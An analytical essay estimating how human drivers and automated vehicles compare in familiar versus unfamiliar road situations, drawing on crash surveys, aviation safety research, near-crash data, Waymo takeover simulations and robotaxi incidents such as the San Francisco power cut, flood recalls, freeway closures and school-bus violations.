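The figures for distraction and fatigue are probably too low. Police can test a driver's blood for alcohol, but they often have to take the driver's word about a phone or a lack of sleep. Cameras give a better view, and a large US study used them to record every trip of more than 3,000 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions Among At-Risk Drivers*, by Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues, reviewed 369 of the crashes. Recognition errors were the main factor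 in 56%, compared with 41% of the driver-assigned crashes in NHTSA's survey. Distraction, inside or outside the car, was the main factor in about a third. Many of the crashes were minor, and the sample included many teenagers and people over 70, so the proportion might differ for fatal crashes.

Driver error was the main factor in 97% of these crashes, but the selection criteria nearly guaranteed that result. Seacrist and colleagues kept only crashes in which the volunteer had made an obvious error, and excluded others, such as those where a deer suddenly appeared. Environmental factors still contributed to 33% of the crashes they kept, and to 44% of the most severe.

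### A rule for sorting crash reports

None of these sources sorts crashes by familiarity, so estimating w requires a separate rule. One workable rule is to describe the physical situation a few seconds before the driver's first mistake, leaving out the driver's condition and the outcome. The situation counts as familiar if a typical driver in that area meets that kind of situation at least once a year, and as unfamiliar otherwise.

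The sorting has to ignore the driver's condition, because a clear road at night is just as ordinary when the driver is drunk. The rule defines familiarity for a typical driver because human and machine need the same list of situations, and a new driver finds much of driving unfamiliar. Singh's databook lists inexperience, discomfort with the traffic or a similar factor for 7.6% of vehicles, and sorting by each person's own history would move many of those crashes out of w. The sorter should classify each vehicle in a collision separately, since a wrong-way driver is an unfamiliar event only for the people coming towards him.

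Three of the survey's cases show how the rule works.

- A 22-year-old woman rolled an SUV on a rural expressway curve in steady rain. She was tired and worried about her brother, and she knew neither the road nor the vehicle well. The researchers assigned the crash to her, for driving too fast for the conditions. A wet curve is something drivers meet many times a year, so this is a **familiar** situation, even though the particular road was new to her.
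- A 63-year-old woman drove into a junction without stopping because leaves and branches completely covered the stop sign. She was on a route that she seldom took. The researchers assigned the crash to the road. Typical drivers rarely meet a completely hidden stop sign on a road that crosses fast, unstopped traffic, so this one is **unfamiliar**.
- The Toyota with the bald tyres slid on a quarter of an inch of standing water. The researchers assigned the crash to the vehicle. Rain on a curve is **familiar**, and tyres that wear out over months are more like a driver's fatigue than like a sudden event. A blowout would have gone the other way.

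The second case is debatable. The junction would have looked to an attentive driver like an ordinary one without a sign, so someone could argue that the situation was familiar. The rule is based on what was there rather than how it looked, because otherwise any well-hidden hazard would count as familiar.

The once-a-year threshold is also arbitrary. Requiring an encounter every month would classify the first snow of winter as unfamiliar and lower w. People sorting the reports will also disagree. When two trained people independently chose the main factor for each crash in the video study, they agreed 73% of the time, and they listed exactly the same contributing factors in only 24% of crashes. Two people should therefore sort each report without seeing each other's answers. They should set aside reports with too little detail to sort, then calculate w twice, once counting those reports as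 familiar and once counting them as unfamiliar.

### What range the evidence allows

Nobody appears to have sorted the survey's files this way, but its published totals give rough limits. Most of the crashes began in ordinary circumstances, with clear weather in 74% and daylight in 71%. The critical event was a vehicle turning or crossing at a junction in 36% of crashes, a vehicle running off the road in 22%, and another vehicle ahead in the lane, usually stopped, in 17%.

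The table gives a low and a high count of the crashes that might be unfamiliar. The survey recorded some factors by vehicle instead of by crash. The shares for those factors are the largest possible, because every affected vehicle is counted as a separate crash.

| What the researchers recorded | Share of crashes | Low count of unfamiliar | High count of unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event was an object or animal, a vehicle problem or a poor road surface | 4.5% | 2.3% (half) | 4.5% (all) |
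| Something interrupted the flow of traffic | up to 26.1% | 0 | 8.7% (a third) |
| Missing sign or signal, other road problem, glare, debris or smoke | up to 5.7% | 0 | 5.7% (all) |
| Total | | 2.3% | 18.9% |
| Familiar share, w | | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The fractions are guesses. The low count assumes that local drivers meet about half of the animals, icy patches and similar hazards in some form every year. The high count includes a third of the traffic interruptions because that category mixes ordinary congestion with earlier crashes, emergency vehicles and objects in the road. It also counts all glare as unfamiliar, which is too generous because anyone who commutes towards a low sun is used to it.

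The survey leaves out the hours after midnight, and including them would probably raise w by adding drunk drivers on empty roads. Including minor crashes might lower w, because many collisions with deer damage the car but don't require an ambulance. The table also has no entry for bizarre behaviour by other people, such as driving the wrong way, and adding one would lower w a little. The data are old, but the National Academies cite an analysis of crashes from 2017 to 2020 that still found human factors in more than 95% of them. This suggests that the general pattern has not changed much, though the analysis does not separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

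We can therefore be fairly confident that most of the harm from human driving arises in familiar situations. Because the high count is so generous, w seems more likely to be above 0.9 than below it, but the evidence for any particular value between 0.81 and 0.98 is weak. If machines avoid 80% of familiar harm, the break-even ratio across that range runs from about 4 to 40.

The range applies when all crashes count equally. A value weighted by deaths is even less certain. The drunk-driving figures suggest that it is also high, but the researchers investigated only 119 fatal crashes. Even if they had classified every one correctly, the margin of error would be at least five percentage points either way for a w near 0.9.

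For crashes in general, someone could narrow the range with fairly little work by applying the rule to the survey's case files, which contain written accounts, diagrams and photographs. A simple random sample of 400 cases would estimate w to within about three percentage points if w is near 0.9. The survey's uneven weights would widen that margin somewhat, and disagreement between the people sorting the cases could easily widen it further.

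## Estimating the harm people prevent in unfamiliar conditions

The crash survey gives rough limits for the share of human harm that arises in unfamiliar situations, but crash files leave out the unfamiliar events that people handled well. Researchers have tried to count these successes in aviation, where airlines record flights in detail, and to a lesser extent on the road.

### Why successes are missing from the data

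In the Second World War, a team deciding where to add armour to Allied aircraft plotted the bullet holes on the planes that came back. The holes formed clusters, but Abraham Wald, who oversaw the work, reasoned that the armour should go where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not made it home. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a study for NASA, uses the story to argue that aviation safety also relies on an unrepresentative sample.

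Aviation accident investigation has the opposite bias. Wald's team could examine only the planes that survived, whereas accident investigators mostly examine those that were lost. For every accident they study closely, millions of flights go well and get very little attention.

Holbrook and colleagues take their alternative from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who calls the usual approach Safety I. Under Safety I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the causes of accidents and remove them, and they tend to see people as a liability. Under Hollnagel's Safety II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. On this view, people are an asset because they keep adjusting their work to conditions the designers did not fully anticipate, so investigators should study ordinary working days as well as accidents. Holbrook and colleagues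 regard the two approaches as complementary.

The choice between them affects decisions about automation. In its 2016 plan for air taxis, Uber identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes pilots make flying less safe on balance, when nobody has counted the accidents pilots prevent. The same objection applies to concluding from the 94% figure for road crashes alone that cars should drive themselves.

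One difficulty with Safety II is that an uneventful flight doesn't prove the crew did anything useful. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing classifications of pilots' behaviour tend to confuse good actions with good outcomes. Pilots and controllers also have little reason to report their successes, because they see coping with disturbances as part of the job.

### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

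In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a talk about the same project, Holbrook (2019) used what he called a thought experiment to try to quantify the pilot interventions that accident files leave out. He started with 244 million jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, of which 388 ended in accidents, or one in about 629,000. Earlier research had implicated human error in 70% to 80% of accidents, and the higher figure gives 310 accidents. According to an expert group's 2013 report, pilots intervene to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. A fifth of the flights without an accident is 48.8 million. Dividing that by 310 gives about 157,000 interventions for every accident in which human error played a part.

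The NASA team repeated the figure in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, and concluded that "pilots cause safety every day". The union was campaigning at the time to keep at least two pilots in every airliner, and the figure helps its case.

The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio compares two different kinds of event. The 310 are accidents. The 48.8 million are flights on which a crew dealt with a malfunction, and many of them would presumably have landed safely even if the crew had done nothing. To turn interventions into prevented accidents, we need another factor:

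accidents prevented = interventions × chance of an accident if nobody had acted

Holbrook's sources do not contain that chance. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Chance of an accident if nobody had acted | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented per accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
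| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

The figure of 157,000 would be a count of prevented accidents only if a fifth of all airline flights would have had an accident without the crew. If 1 in 1,000 malfunctions would have led to an accident without the crew, pilots would still have prevented far more accidents than their errors contributed to. At 1 in 100,000, the numbers of accidents prevented and contributed to are close, and at 1 in a million, pilots would have contributed to more accidents than they prevented. Airliners have backups for most important systems, so a low chance seems plausible for a typical malfunction. A few very dangerous malfunctions could still account for most of the accidents that pilots prevented.

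The 20% figure also covers only malfunctions, so it omits the storms and traffic conflicts that crews avoid. Better data on these would raise the count of interventions, though each would need its own estimate of what would have happened if the crew had not acted.

Many of these interventions should also be counted as responses to familiar situations, because airline pilots practise engine failures and other malfunctions in simulators and have written checklists for them. Software could follow many of the same checklists, so it is more useful to compare the pilots' actions with what an automated system would have done than with an empty cockpit. The double engine failure over the Hudson was an exception, but nobody knows how many of the 48.8 million flights resembled it.

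Holbrook's survey of control-tower staff comes a little closer to unfamiliar situations. Three-quarters said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions their written procedures did not specify. These are self-reports, and a controller may have made the same decision many times before.

Holbrook and colleagues came closest to estimating the missing chance, using flight recorder data. They trained a neural network on 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down and 500 that were not, so that it could recognise the patterns that came before the excess speed. Then they searched the normal flights for any that had seemed likely, partway down, to end up too fast. In one, the aircraft was descending unusually steeply and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent, after which the network's estimate of the risk fell.

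This method can find probable saves that nobody reported. But going too fast at 1,000 feet is a warning sign, not an accident. Half of the sample had the problem, so a score of 0.5 would not mean a 50% chance in everyday flying, where the problem is much rarer. Even a good estimate for airliners would be hard to apply to cars. Two trained pilots at altitude may have minutes to work on a problem, while a driver often has a second or two and has never practised for it.

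### What near-crashes can show

Near-crashes are the closest thing to recorded successes on the road. In a near-crash, somebody has to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. Researchers find near-crashes by putting cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed one such study, the 100-Car study. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes.

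Reacting surely does prevent crashes, but the definition exaggerates the contrast, because an event counts as a near-crash only if someone takes evasive action. The number of successes also depends on the definition. VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute behind the study, counted 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. That makes 11 escapes per crash if only the near-crashes count, and about 131 if the milder incidents count too. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, which covers the later camera study of more than 3,000 volunteers, lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or fewer than two escapes per crash.

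Guo and colleagues found that the ratio of near-crashes to crashes changed with traffic density, the road surface and whether the road was straight or curved, so an analyst has no constant for converting near-crashes into prevented crashes. Jenny Jonasson and a co-author found a "severe discrepancy" in the same data between the near-crashes and the rear-end crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) is more positive. It rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and concluded that they are useful for studying moderate and severe crashes, but that the most extreme crashes need more work. Those crashes matter most in a sum weighted by deaths.

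A near-crash may also be an escape from a danger that the driver created. In the 100-Car data, each additional near-crash was associated with 23% more expected crashes for that driver. If every near-crash counted as harm prevented, the most dangerous drivers would get the most credit. Someone who slows down early because the road ahead looks odd, and so never has to brake hard, would get no credit. Half of the near-crashes also involved a vehicle ahead, which is about the most familiar hazard in driving.

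### Replaying the moments when a person took over

Test drivers in automated cars offer a more direct way to estimate what would have happened without a person. When a test driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the software would have done if it had kept control. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports such simulations for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019.

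They gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the takeover and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. If its path overlapped with that of another road user, they ran the scene again with a model of how that person would have braked or swerved. Twenty-seven takeovers led to a simulated contact, and more than 99.9% led to none. Those two figures imply more than 27,000 takeovers, of which fewer than 1 in 1,000 prevented a contact of any kind. (The total includes every time someone switched off the automated mode, whatever the reason.)

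Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts over the same miles and in a small amount of driverless operation, so by this estimate the test drivers prevented more than half of the 47 contacts that would otherwise have happened. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

A few of the simulated collisions came from events that would surprise anyone. In one, late at night, a car drove the wrong way towards the Waymo in the Waymo's lane. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result assumes the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. Four other collisions began with a much more ordinary event, when a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo slowed for a right turn.

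These replays measure how well alert, trained test drivers made up for the weaknesses of Waymo's software in 2019. Ordinary drivers are less attentive, and the software has changed a great deal since. A takeover is also better evidence of what was difficult for the machine than of what is unfamiliar to people.

Any replay also depends on how the simulated people behave. Waymo's models gave a single fixed response to each situation, although real drivers vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated share of collisions a skilled, attentive driver could prevent depends strongly on which driver model is used. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a pilot test with a standard driver model produced no collisions when the car ahead braked, because the model's default settings keep such large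 gaps between cars. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive to make the tests realistic.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a paper on automatic emergency braking, replaces the driver's real response with constant acceleration to represent someone who has not noticed the danger. This assumption is reasonable for testing a brake system, but it would greatly overstate the harm people prevent if they were likely to notice the danger a moment later.

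### Why counting takeovers is not enough

Counting takeovers is much easier than replaying them, and California required companies to count them for over a decade. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, says the department did not design the reports for comparing companies. People make comparisons anyway. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's test cars went from 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have got worse, but Nuro could also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner.

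California has now dropped the requirement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had to report precautionary and routine takeovers, and that the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The hard-braking data could eventually provide something like a near-crash rate for machines. Like the human rate, it would miss the dangers a car avoids by slowing early.

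### How people fail when something surprises them

People have also failed many times in unusual events. A much-cited review from 2000 estimated that drivers start to brake 0.70 to 0.75 seconds after a signal they fully expect, 1.25 seconds after a common but unexpected one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds after a surprise such as something suddenly entering their path. At 60 mph, a surprised driver travels about 66 feet farther before braking than one who fully expects the signal.

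Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) argue in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* that fixed reaction times are misleading. They studied recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the vehicle ahead started to grow quickly in their view, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. A driver who seems slow to react to brake lights may therefore be reacting quickly to a danger that became obvious only after the lights came on.

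Their evidence concerns rear-end collisions, though, where the correct response is familiar. Working out what to do can take longer than noticing that something is wrong. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) cites a road-design rule that drivers need 4 to 6 seconds to adapt to unusual or complex demands, on top of the normal time for a sudden stop. A car at 60 mph travels about 350 to 530 feet in those extra seconds. The rule is meant for road design and is probably generous, but it suggests that people improvise much better when they can slow down first.

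Drivers can also react quickly and do the wrong thing. A driver who drifts off the edge of the road may steer back so sharply that the car crosses into oncoming traffic or rolls over. DriveSmartBC's *Run Off Road Crashes* summarises NHTSA figures in which performance errors, such as this overcorrection, account for 27.7% of run-off-road crashes. That is a much larger share than in the crash survey as a whole.

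Spainhour and Mishra found that in fatal run-off-road crashes, drivers were more than 50% more likely to have overcorrected where the road had rumble strips, the grooves that make a loud noise under the tyres. They suggest that the noise and vibration may contribute to panic. Another possible explanation, following Wald's reasoning, is that rumble strips probably help many drivers steer back safely, and those drivers don't appear in records of fatal crashes. Overcorrections could then make up a larger share of the remaining crashes even if the strips caused no panic.

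The rule for sorting crash reports classes most of these crashes as familiar harm, because the driver was on an ordinary road before drifting off it. They are still evidence about unfamiliar situations, because few people have practised recovering a car at speed. A driver who swerves round a mattress needs the same skill.

Some people also drown after driving into floodwater, so common sense about creeks does not stop everyone. But deaths alone cannot show how good people's judgment is, because nobody counts the drivers who reached the water and turned round.

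### What to put into the sum

The human crash rate already reflects the harm people prevent, because it leaves out the crashes they avoided. Crediting them separately for preventing that harm would count the same skill twice. If people have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, and between 81% and 98% of those happen in familiar situations, then between 0.08 and 0.76 crashes per million miles driven happen in unfamiliar ones.

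To estimate how a machine without people's skill at preventing harm would do, we need the number of unfamiliar events, including those in which people prevented harm. The camera studies can suggest a minimum. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* puts the distance driven in the larger study at about 35 million miles, which means roughly 122 crashes and near-crashes per million miles. Suppose that 5% of them began in unfamiliar situations, matching the familiar share of 0.95 in the earlier example. That gives about 6 unfamiliar emergencies per million miles. People would have 0.2 police-reported crashes in those 6 emergencies, or about 3 per 100 emergencies. A machine that avoided 80% of familiar crashes would have as many crashes overall as people if it crashed in a little over half of the unfamiliar emergencies.

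That limit is too lenient because the 6 events leave out everything drivers handled without braking or swerving hard. If drivers handled ten events this way for every emergency, which is purely a guess, there would be about 67 unfamiliar events per million miles. People would crash in about 0.3 of every 100, and the machine's limit would fall to about 5 in 100.

A human crash chance of 3 in 100 is therefore a sensible high starting value. It could be too low if people do much worse in strange emergencies than in ordinary ones, which is possible given the evidence on slow decisions and overcorrection. The data don't establish a firm lower limit, so the calculation should also be run with values such as 1, 0.3 and 0.1 in 100, adjusting the number of events each time to keep the human crash rate the same. If the machine does better than people only at the high end of that range, its advantage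 depends on an untested assumption about human skill.

The larger camera study recorded more than a million hours of video, which researchers could search for events such as dead traffic signals, flooded lanes and debris. At 20 unfamiliar events per million miles, the recordings would contain about 700. That would be enough to count the ones drivers handled calmly instead of guessing, although the rarest and deadliest events might not appear at all.

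## Recording what machines do in unfamiliar conditions

Most of what outsiders know about robotaxis in unusual situations comes from recall filings, company statements and news reports. These sources describe failures in detail but seldom include the number of similar situations the cars handled well. Recording every incident on the same form makes missing information obvious and shows where each incident belongs in the comparison with human failures.

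| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| What was unusual, and whether a typical local driver meets it at least once a year | Assigns the harm to the routine reduction, r, or to the unfamiliar-harm ratio, k |
| Whether the machine recognised the situation | Separates missed hazards from wrong responses |
| What the machine did, including any request for remote assistance | Shows whether its fallback worked |
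| What harm followed, including delays to other people | Gives the severity |
| How often it happened, per mile or per encounter | Gives the frequency and the chance of failure |
| How people fare in the same kind of event | Gives the human figure for comparison |

The once-a-year test is the same as the one for human crash reports. The last two rows are usually the hardest to fill in.

### The San Francisco power cut

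On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reported that Waymo's cars stopped at dead traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, and that other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident saw five of the cars crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

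Dead traffic signals are familiar to people in California. Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that this "is not an edge case" because the state "loses power all the time".

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it goes. That day, the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

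A queue like this can grow quickly even when requests only slightly exceed capacity. Suppose five assistants can each answer one request a minute, and six requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by one car a minute, so after two hours 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 24 minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented, because Waymo's account gives none for its assistants. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that poor handling of the queue can make the delays compound. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered.

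Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they got into trouble. Waymo's explanation, published on 23 December, largely supports him. A design decision also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

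Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when there is a regional power cut, so they can cross dark signals more decisively. That should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but each request a car skips is a lost chance for a person to catch a mistake. Whether the change reduces harm overall depends on how often the human assistants were correcting the cars, which Waymo has not published.

Reports of the power cut mention no injuries, but Mayor Daniel Lurie said that robotaxis had blocked some emergency vehicles and that he had called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. If a patient suffered because an ambulance arrived late, no crash report would show it. A full record would include how long each car blocked a lane and how many emergency vehicles it delayed.

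The 7,000 figure is unusually useful because it includes the encounters that went well, but Waymo did not say how many cars stalled. The failure rate was about 1% if 70 of the crossings involved a long delay, and about 10% if 700 did. The human record for the day is also incomplete. Police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised people to stay at home, so human drivers evidently didn't manage every junction without help.

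### When stopping and asking for help is safe

When a robotaxi's software can't interpret a situation, the car usually slows down, stops and requests remote assistance. This is a sensible fallback, because a car that has stopped in a safe place doesn't need to interpret the situation immediately. In the best case, an event that nobody at the company foresaw delays the passenger by a minute or two.

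For that to happen, the software has to detect that it is unsure, and the car has to stop somewhere other people can easily see and avoid it. The assistant has to answer quickly and correctly, and the car has to be able to act on the answer. On a quiet residential street, a failure at one of these steps may only annoy the driver behind.

The same stop can be dangerous in a live freeway lane. Traffic may approach at 65 mph, and some drivers will be as inattentive as the one who hit the queue near Kenly. At a busy junction, the main danger may instead be to someone whose ambulance is delayed. In both places, the potential harm grows the longer the car waits.

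When a car can't continue, it should reach a state the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. In his view, a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably at Level 3, where the technology still depends on a person to step in. Whatever the right label, an analyst should count the time a car spends stopped in traffic as exposure to harm.

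On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her along. Pulling over is normally a good response to a collision, but the car's system had wrongly assessed this one, and moving again added to her injuries.

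California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless operations. InsideEVs reports that the DMV also accused the company of failing at first to disclose all the video. Most of the form depends on the operator's camera footage and logs, so an operator that withholds them can make an incident look much less serious than it was.

### Flooded roads

On the form, the San Antonio flood incident counts as a wrong response to a hazard the car had recognised. The car did not stop to request help. A lane flooded too deeply to cross is probably unfamiliar to a typical driver, even in Texas, so the incident belongs in k. The only harm was to the car, which was empty.

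NHTSA's recall filing covers systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness could have existed for years before anyone noticed it, though the filing doesn't establish when it began. The filing also doesn't give the number of flooded lanes that Waymo's cars had met, and that number is missing for human drivers too. One failure in 500 flooded lanes would be a much better record than one in three.

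Waymo's first remedy, keeping its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, didn't fully work. In late May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Keeping cars away from water requires predicting well where it will be, and a storm can flood a street that has no history of flooding.

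Suspending the whole service is a cruder but more reliable protection. It also keeps the cars off the road during some of the most dangerous hours of the year, so a fair human benchmark should exclude the same hours.

### Closed freeway lanes and police instructions

Waymo opened its freeway rides in November 2025, according to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* NHTSA's filing for the June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles describes 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a passenger in one of them said it "started freaking out" as it approached the merge.

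According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either or both problems may have been present in each case. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to them on 25 June. The new software ranks construction zones above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one.

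More Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents that list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The documents list no collisions or injuries. In late November Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a final fix.

Reports differ on the size of this recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles from the recall documents, and so does Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, mentions a report of 3,871. The June filing has the same number, so the report may have repeated the older figure by mistake.

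Two of the autumn incidents led California's DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working.

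Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them. To get the restriction lifted, the company has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This standard is demanding because a car that enters a closed lane endangers workers, but stopping suddenly to avoid a lane that might be closed endangers the traffic behind.

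Closed lanes are familiar to most drivers, so these failures reduce r. The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280, called a traffic break, is much less familiar. A patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. His first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until an officer swerved in front of it.

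This comparison is good evidence for the sceptics, because the human driver needed no training for this particular event. Hogan could rely on the general knowledge that police who are swerving with their lights on want other drivers to stay back. He is only one driver, though, and he assumes that everyone else would have done the same. Human drivers do sometimes try to pass police, but a Waymo doing so is more likely to attract millions of viewers.

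The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person who loses sight of an officer behind a passing van normally assumes the officer is still there and the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

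### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that were loading or unloading children with their red lights flashing, as drivers in the United States are generally required to do. Most drivers meet such buses many times a year. The rule is in every driving handbook, and following it takes no improvisation.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives an unusually clear explanation of how a Waymo car could fail to remain stopped for a school bus. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted the behaviour of other road users differently. Using the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on to clear the road while the stop arm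 was still out.

The car had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly, but then a courtesy rule overrode a safety rule. The construction-zone recall has a similar cause, since the software sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane. A person could make such a mistake, but would be unlikely to start making it overnight. Every car that received the software update acquired the fault, including cars whose earlier software had handled the same situation without it.

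The school-bus failures are mostly cases of an ordinary rule badly applied, so they belong in r, even though a bus stop may sometimes present the machine with an unusual combination of positions and movements. In the incident that started the federal investigation, a Waymo in Atlanta approached from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, passing near children who were getting off. The angle may have been unusual for the software, but a typical driver would have known to wait.

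#### Did the fix work?

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. By then Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road during one of them, and five happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had fixed the problem. Some of those five may have happened before every car had the update.

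The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a message from NHTSA to Waymo, asked whether the company had done so. Stopping at those times would have been a temporary change to the operating domain, like the one for floods, and school bus times are much easier to predict than floods.

In January 2026 a different part of the system, remote assistance, failed. A Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the courtesy rule could not have prevented this, because the software had already stopped the car in a suitable place and sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly.

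This incident is also one of the few that show how people behaved in the same situation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo past the bus. The incident doesn't give a human failure rate, since an investigation of vehicles that passed a bus would naturally find several. But it suggests that we shouldn't compare machines with flawless human drivers, and the texting driver in Wisconsin did far worse at a bus stop than any Waymo has.

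On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified came after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the weekly rate, because the period after it was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the last car received the update, and the following year contained roughly four times as many school weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout that year, the weekly rate could have fallen by more than two-thirds even though most incidents came after the fix.

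If they came mainly in the first few months, the improvement was much smaller. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which would fit slow improvement after further changes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing hides the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't yet tell which account is right.

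Dividing citations by miles gives only a rough idea of how common the problem was. The recall filing lists 12 citations for the faulty behaviour. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or 18 million over the nine weeks, which makes one citation per 1.5 million miles. But a violation is cited only if somebody notices it, and while the Austin bus had cameras, many other buses may not.

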